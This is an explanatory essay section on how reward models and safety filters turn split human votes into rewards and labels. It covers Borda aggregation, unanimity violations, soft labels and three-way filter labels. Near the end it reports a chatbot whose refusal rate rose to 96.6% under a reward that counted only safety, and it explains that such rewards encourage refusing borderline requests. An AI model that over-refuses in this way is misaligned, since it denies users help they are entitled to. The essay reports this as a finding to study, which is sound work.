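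The fitted reward gap between two replies depends on the share of votes, not their number. A vote of 507 to 493 gives a gap of 0.03, while a vote of 12 to 0 pushes the gap up without limit. On the evidence view, if the raters are equally reliable, the first vote is the better evidence because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. Bradley–Terry fitting estimates how often people pick a reply, not whether they are right.

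The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves them unchanged. This means no particular reward marks the point at which a reply becomes harmful. A developer who wants such a point has to add it afterwards.

### What a gap of 0.41 leaves open

Very different groups of people can produce the same 60% share. The table describes three populations a team might draw its raters from, on the assumption that people who see no difference between the replies pick one at random.

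| Population | Share picking the gentle reply | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, changes answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, picking the gentle reply 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% firmly prefer the gentle reply and 40% the blunt one | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer the gentle reply and 80% see no difference | 60% | 48% | 40% |

The fitted gap is 0.41 in every row. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no formula could tell the three populations apart from these votes, because when raters are anonymous and must pick one reply, even unlimited votes reveal only the overall balance between the replies. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and offering a "neither" option shows how many people have no preference. Repeated questions alone would distinguish these three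 populations, but a team generally needs both methods, because repetition cannot separate people who see no difference from people who waver evenly between the replies.

The cause of a split matters because a team might reasonably average out wavering, give firm camps different chatbots, and ask more questions where most people see no difference. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that anonymous votes cannot justify choosing any one of these responses over the others. They tested their methods only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. Raters who remember their first answer would look firmer than they are.

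Even when raters divide into firm camps, they may not be disagreeing about harm. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear tasks or differences in response style, where some people prefer longer answers.

The gap also doesn't measure how much more harmful one reply is than the other. All five raters agree that upsetting a reader for 60 minutes is worse than upsetting them for 59, if the replies are otherwise identical. If the raters consider only harm, their unanimous votes push the gap between those two replies up without limit, even though the harm differs by only one minute. The gentle and blunt replies may differ far more in how they affect the novelist and still end up only 0.41 apart.

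In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions to illustrate how information about intensity is lost. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten. The information does more good than harm on average (2 units against 0.8), but four fifths of the votes go against it, so its reward is 1.39 lower than the reward for leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only three units each, the information would do more harm than good, but the votes and the reward gap would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

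The gap of 0.41 is not a degree of truth either. The logistic function converts it back to 0.6, the share of raters who picked the gentle reply, and a share of speakers does not measure how true a statement is, as Black's measure of usage already showed.

### A hidden Borda count

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who cast each vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but is missing from the input, and they prove that Bradley–Terry fitting combines votes across it by the Borda count. For example, suppose we add a harsh reply that makes the same criticisms as the blunt one but would upset the novelist for 120 minutes. The first three raters still rank the gentle reply first and rank the harsh one last. The other two, whose thresholds are 240 and 1,440 minutes, rank the blunt reply first, then the harsh one, then the gentle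 one.

| Reply | Three raters | Two raters | Borda points (2, 1, 0) | Average share of votes won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | first | last | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Blunt | second | first | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Harsh | last | second | 2 | 20% | 0 |

Raters prefer the gentle reply to each of the others by three votes to two, but the reward model gives the blunt reply the highest reward. Before the harsh reply was added to the comparison, the gentle reply's reward was 0.41 higher than the blunt reply's. Now it is 0.31 lower, although no rater has changed their mind about those two replies and none prefers the harsh reply to the blunt one. The model predicts that only 42% of raters would pick the gentle reply over the blunt one, when 60% did.

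Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When each pair appears equally often, the proof is as follows.

1. At the best fit, the share of votes that the model predicts for a reply, averaged over its opponents, equals the share it actually won. If the prediction were too low, raising that reply's reward would improve the fit.
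2. A reply with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against any given opponent, so its average is higher too.
3. The order of the rewards is therefore the order of the average shares, which is the order of the Borda points.

The proof assumes that the model can assign any reward to any reply and that the team knows the true share of votes for each pair. Replies that appear as opponents more often count for more in the average. The choice of which replies to compare can therefore determine which one wins, and language models tend to generate many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. This requires someone to define how similar two replies must be to count as close.

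If the team takes the majority label for each pair before fitting, the rewards follow a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. The gentle reply wins two, the blunt reply one and the harsh reply none, so the gentle reply comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take majority labels before fitting.

The Borda result has some merit. No rater puts the blunt reply last, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable replies over those with narrower but more intense support. Critics answer that the rule rewards blandness. On the decision view, a team could adopt either rule for good reasons, but a developer who thinks of fitting as mere measurement will have adopted one without considering the other.

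Hidden context can also include differences in what "better" means. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which Anthropic had asked raters to choose the more helpful reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other. They then measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving the harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half did so 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 4%, and one trained on both 25%. The model trained on both had learned a compromise between the two criteria, which no rater had been asked to make. When they instead had a model estimate a range of scores for each reply and judged replies by the bottom of that range, the rate fell to between 13% and 20%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

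### When the model overrules everyone

Real reward models have to score replies that no rater has seen, so they calculate rewards from features of the text instead of setting each reply's reward separately. Changing the weight on one feature therefore changes many rewards at once. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide class of similar methods can break two conditions in this case.

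- Pareto optimality: the rewards respect unanimous preferences, as in Arrow's weak Pareto condition.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, and some weighted sum could produce that ranking, the rewards follow it.

Failing the second is unsurprising, since the Borda count fails it too, but the Borda count never overrules a unanimous vote. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with a single rater to explain how a weighted sum can overrule one. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the rater gives detail a weight of 0.1 and warmth a weight of 1.

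| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Rater's score | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The rater prefers Z to Y. But if the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1, the model fits the three comparisons best with a weight of almost 1 on detail and about 0.004 on warmth, because X differs so much from the other two replies in detail. Z and Y are so similar that putting them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

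With several raters, disagreement alone can keep a reward model's weights small. When raters split three to two over a pair of replies, the fit gets worse once the gap between the replies' scores exceeds 0.41. In one of Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs, three voters split two to one over every pair of replies except one. They agree on the remaining pair, but the fitted model ranks it wrongly. Disagreement about borderline replies can therefore make the model misrank a pair on which all raters agree.

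Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles, rather than people, as the voters. A violation then means that a reply can get a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. The other reply is determinately better however the two dimensions are weighted, so vagueness can't explain the error.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can persist with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. Better data might help. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the paired replies are always equally far apart, though it can still overrule a majority. Collecting only majority labels does not solve the problem, because Ge and colleagues proved that when rewards are weighted sums, no rule that uses only majority verdicts can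 always respect unanimity. They designed a different rule that respects both unanimity and majorities by filling the ranking one place at a time.

These proofs show that violations can happen, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes rarer as the number of raters grows, so the Pareto condition matters less for large panels than for a handful of principles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, also report a more favourable result by Xiao and others, that reward learning respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But according to Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, that work does not restrict the form of the reward, so it does not answer Ge and colleagues' objection. Nasipuri and colleagues satisfy both conditions by adding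 a small adjustment to each reply's weighted sum. A new reply has no adjustment, so a team can deploy only the weighted sum. On a dataset with separate votes from real people, their version still produced about 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

Ana, Ben and Cara's cycle over the insult, the secret and the advice causes a different problem, because no set of rewards can match its three two-to-one votes. Each text's reward would have to exceed the next one's by ln(2), about 0.69, but the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three texts the same reward and predicts a 50% split on each pair. The cycle would not arise in a model that could not distinguish two of the texts. Dong and colleagues prove that finer features reduce one kind of error but tend to increase another, and in their experiments an intermediate level of detail often worked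 best.

### Five ways to label a disputed text

Developers also train filters directly on labels such as "harmful", without comparisons. For the 60-minute reply they have five main options.

| Label | What it preserves | View it fits best | What the system does when it must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" (majority) | Which side won | Evidence view in clear cases, or decision view if the vote was meant to settle the matter | Treats the reply like one that all five raters call harmful |
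| 0.6 (soft label) | The size of the split, but not its cause | Constitution view, as a record of usage | Depends on the share at which the team sets its cut-off |
| Yes, yes, yes, no, no (one output per rater) | Each rater's pattern of answers | Constitution view with several communities, or decision view | Depends on whose output the team follows |
| "Borderline" | The fact that the case is disputed | Decision view | Depends on whether the team picks a strict or a lenient setting |
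| None (left out) | Nothing about this reply | Evidence view | Extrapolates from other replies |

Soft labels suit the evidence view imperfectly, because the share of raters who choose a label can differ from the probability that the label is correct. If raters are each right 70% of the time, List's formula makes "harmful" 70% probable after a three-to-two vote and 93% after a four-to-one vote, whereas the soft labels would be 0.6 and 0.8.

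Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared majority and soft labels on four preference datasets with split votes. Reward models trained on soft labels produced smaller gaps, as the formula predicts. Neither kind of label always produced the more accurate model. After training on one dataset, the majority-label model ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly on one benchmark, against 71.7% for the soft-label model, but it did worse on a second benchmark (57.1% against 59.3%). Its probabilities on the second benchmark were also further from the recorded choices. The difference was clearest when Fang and colleagues trained a small chatbot against each reward model. With majority labels, the chatbot soon began to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the quality of its responses fell. Another reward model scored that quality, so the result shows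 how far the responses agreed with that model's scoring, not whether any label was correct.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters systematically disagree, the correct training target is the distribution of their answers, which the majority label approximates poorly. This is persuasive if the aim is to predict what people will say. But five raters give only a rough estimate of the distribution. If a population is evenly divided, a panel of five will split three to two in favour of "harmful" 31% of the time. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found that in an image-labelling task, training on individual votes in turn worked better than training on their average when votes were few, and equally well with full distributions.

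Evidence from text is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is about arguments that leave something unstated, not about harm. It found that soft labels raised the share of implicit cases a model detected from 0.608 to 0.706, and raters disagreed most on those cases. The models also differed in their training objective, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, which studied sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels changed which comments the models got right more than they improved the overall match with raters. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-counting method at telling which comments people would dispute, so a model trained to output 0.6 does not reliably recognise a borderline case.

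Keeping one output per rater preserves more of the disagreement, since a developer can see when the same two people always object. Muhumuza and colleagues built such a model for HateXplain, with separate outputs for 106 raters. But the system still needs a single answer. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes an ensemble method that predicts each rater's label and then takes the majority, which removes the disagreement at the last step. A team could instead follow the output that best matches each user, but few users will have labelled enough texts to show which rater they resemble.

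Some safety filters already have a middle label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filters from the Qwen team that classify texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the Aegis filters handle their "needs caution" label the same way, with the defensive version counting such texts as unsafe and the permissive version counting them as safe.

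The Qwen team trained one filter with the extra label and one without it to test what the label adds. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught with the share of its warnings that were right.

| Test set | Two labels only | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
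| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The loose setting does best on the first two sets and the strict setting on the third, because the people who built those sets set different thresholds. A filter with one fixed threshold cannot match them all. But adjusting the setting helps only if the user knows which one to use, and the middle label does not indicate which.

The Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and labelled a text controversial when their predictions conflicted, so this label was also not based on whether people disagreed. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples made a filter more permissive about borderline texts. Changing the mixture of training data can therefore shift a filter's boundary between safe and unsafe, even if every individual label stays the same.

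A program trained without the disputed texts still has to draw a line between harmful and harmless ones. If the team trains only on replies about which the five raters agree, every reply in the data upsets its reader for either less than 10 minutes or at least 1,440. Any line between those durations fits the data perfectly. A program that places the line halfway between the nearest examples will put it at about 725 minutes if it measures time in minutes, and at about 114 minutes if it uses the logarithm of time. The choice of scale, which an engineer may have made for convenience, then determines whether the program classifies a reply that upsets its reader for five hours (300 minutes) as harmful.

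### From a score to an answer

A chatbot has to say something to the novelist, even if its developer has carefully preserved the three-to-two vote. In the standard method, training raises the probability of high-reward replies while keeping the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result as

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

where a larger *β* means that the reward counts for more. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give the gentle and the blunt reply, and the gap is 0.41. If *β* is 1, it will give the gentle reply 60% of the time, in line with the raters. If *β* is 5, it will do so 88% of the time, and if *β* is 10, 98%. A soft label in the data can thus become an almost fixed habit in the chatbot. With majority labels this happens sooner. If training stopped when the gap had reached 5, the chatbot would give the gentle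 reply more than 99% of the time even with a *β* of 1.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different training target, a maximal lottery, which picks replies at random with probabilities such that no alternative would beat it on average. It would choose the insult, the secret and the advice with a probability of one third each. For the novelist, it would always pick the gentle reply, because that reply beats both others, though only by three votes to two. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a model's behaviour proportional to the shares of people who hold different preferences. The novelist would then get a blunt reply about 40% of the time, which is fair to the raters but may not be what she wants from any one conversation.

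A filter that predicts what share of people would call a reply harmful needs a cut-off, and different sites can apply different cut-offs to the same soft labels. With the five raters, a site for children that hides replies at a share of 20% or more would set the limit at 10 minutes, and a site for critics that hides them at 80% or more would set it at 240 minutes.

Training can make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse requests. The Qwen team used its filter to train a chatbot with a reward of 1 for a response classified as safe and 0 for one classified as controversial or unsafe. On a test with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, and an independent filter rated all its responses safe. The team then tried a reward that also included helpfulness and penalised refusals. The refusal rate was 5.3%, and the independent filter rated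 98.1% of responses safe, while a language model acting as judge rated 86.5% safe. The lower refusal rate is not better in itself, since many refusals of harmful prompts were presumably right. But the simpler reward gave a refusal classified as safe the same score as a safe and useful answer, and gave a controversial answer nothing. It therefore encourages a chatbot to refuse borderline requests, regardless of what share of raters would have accepted an answer.
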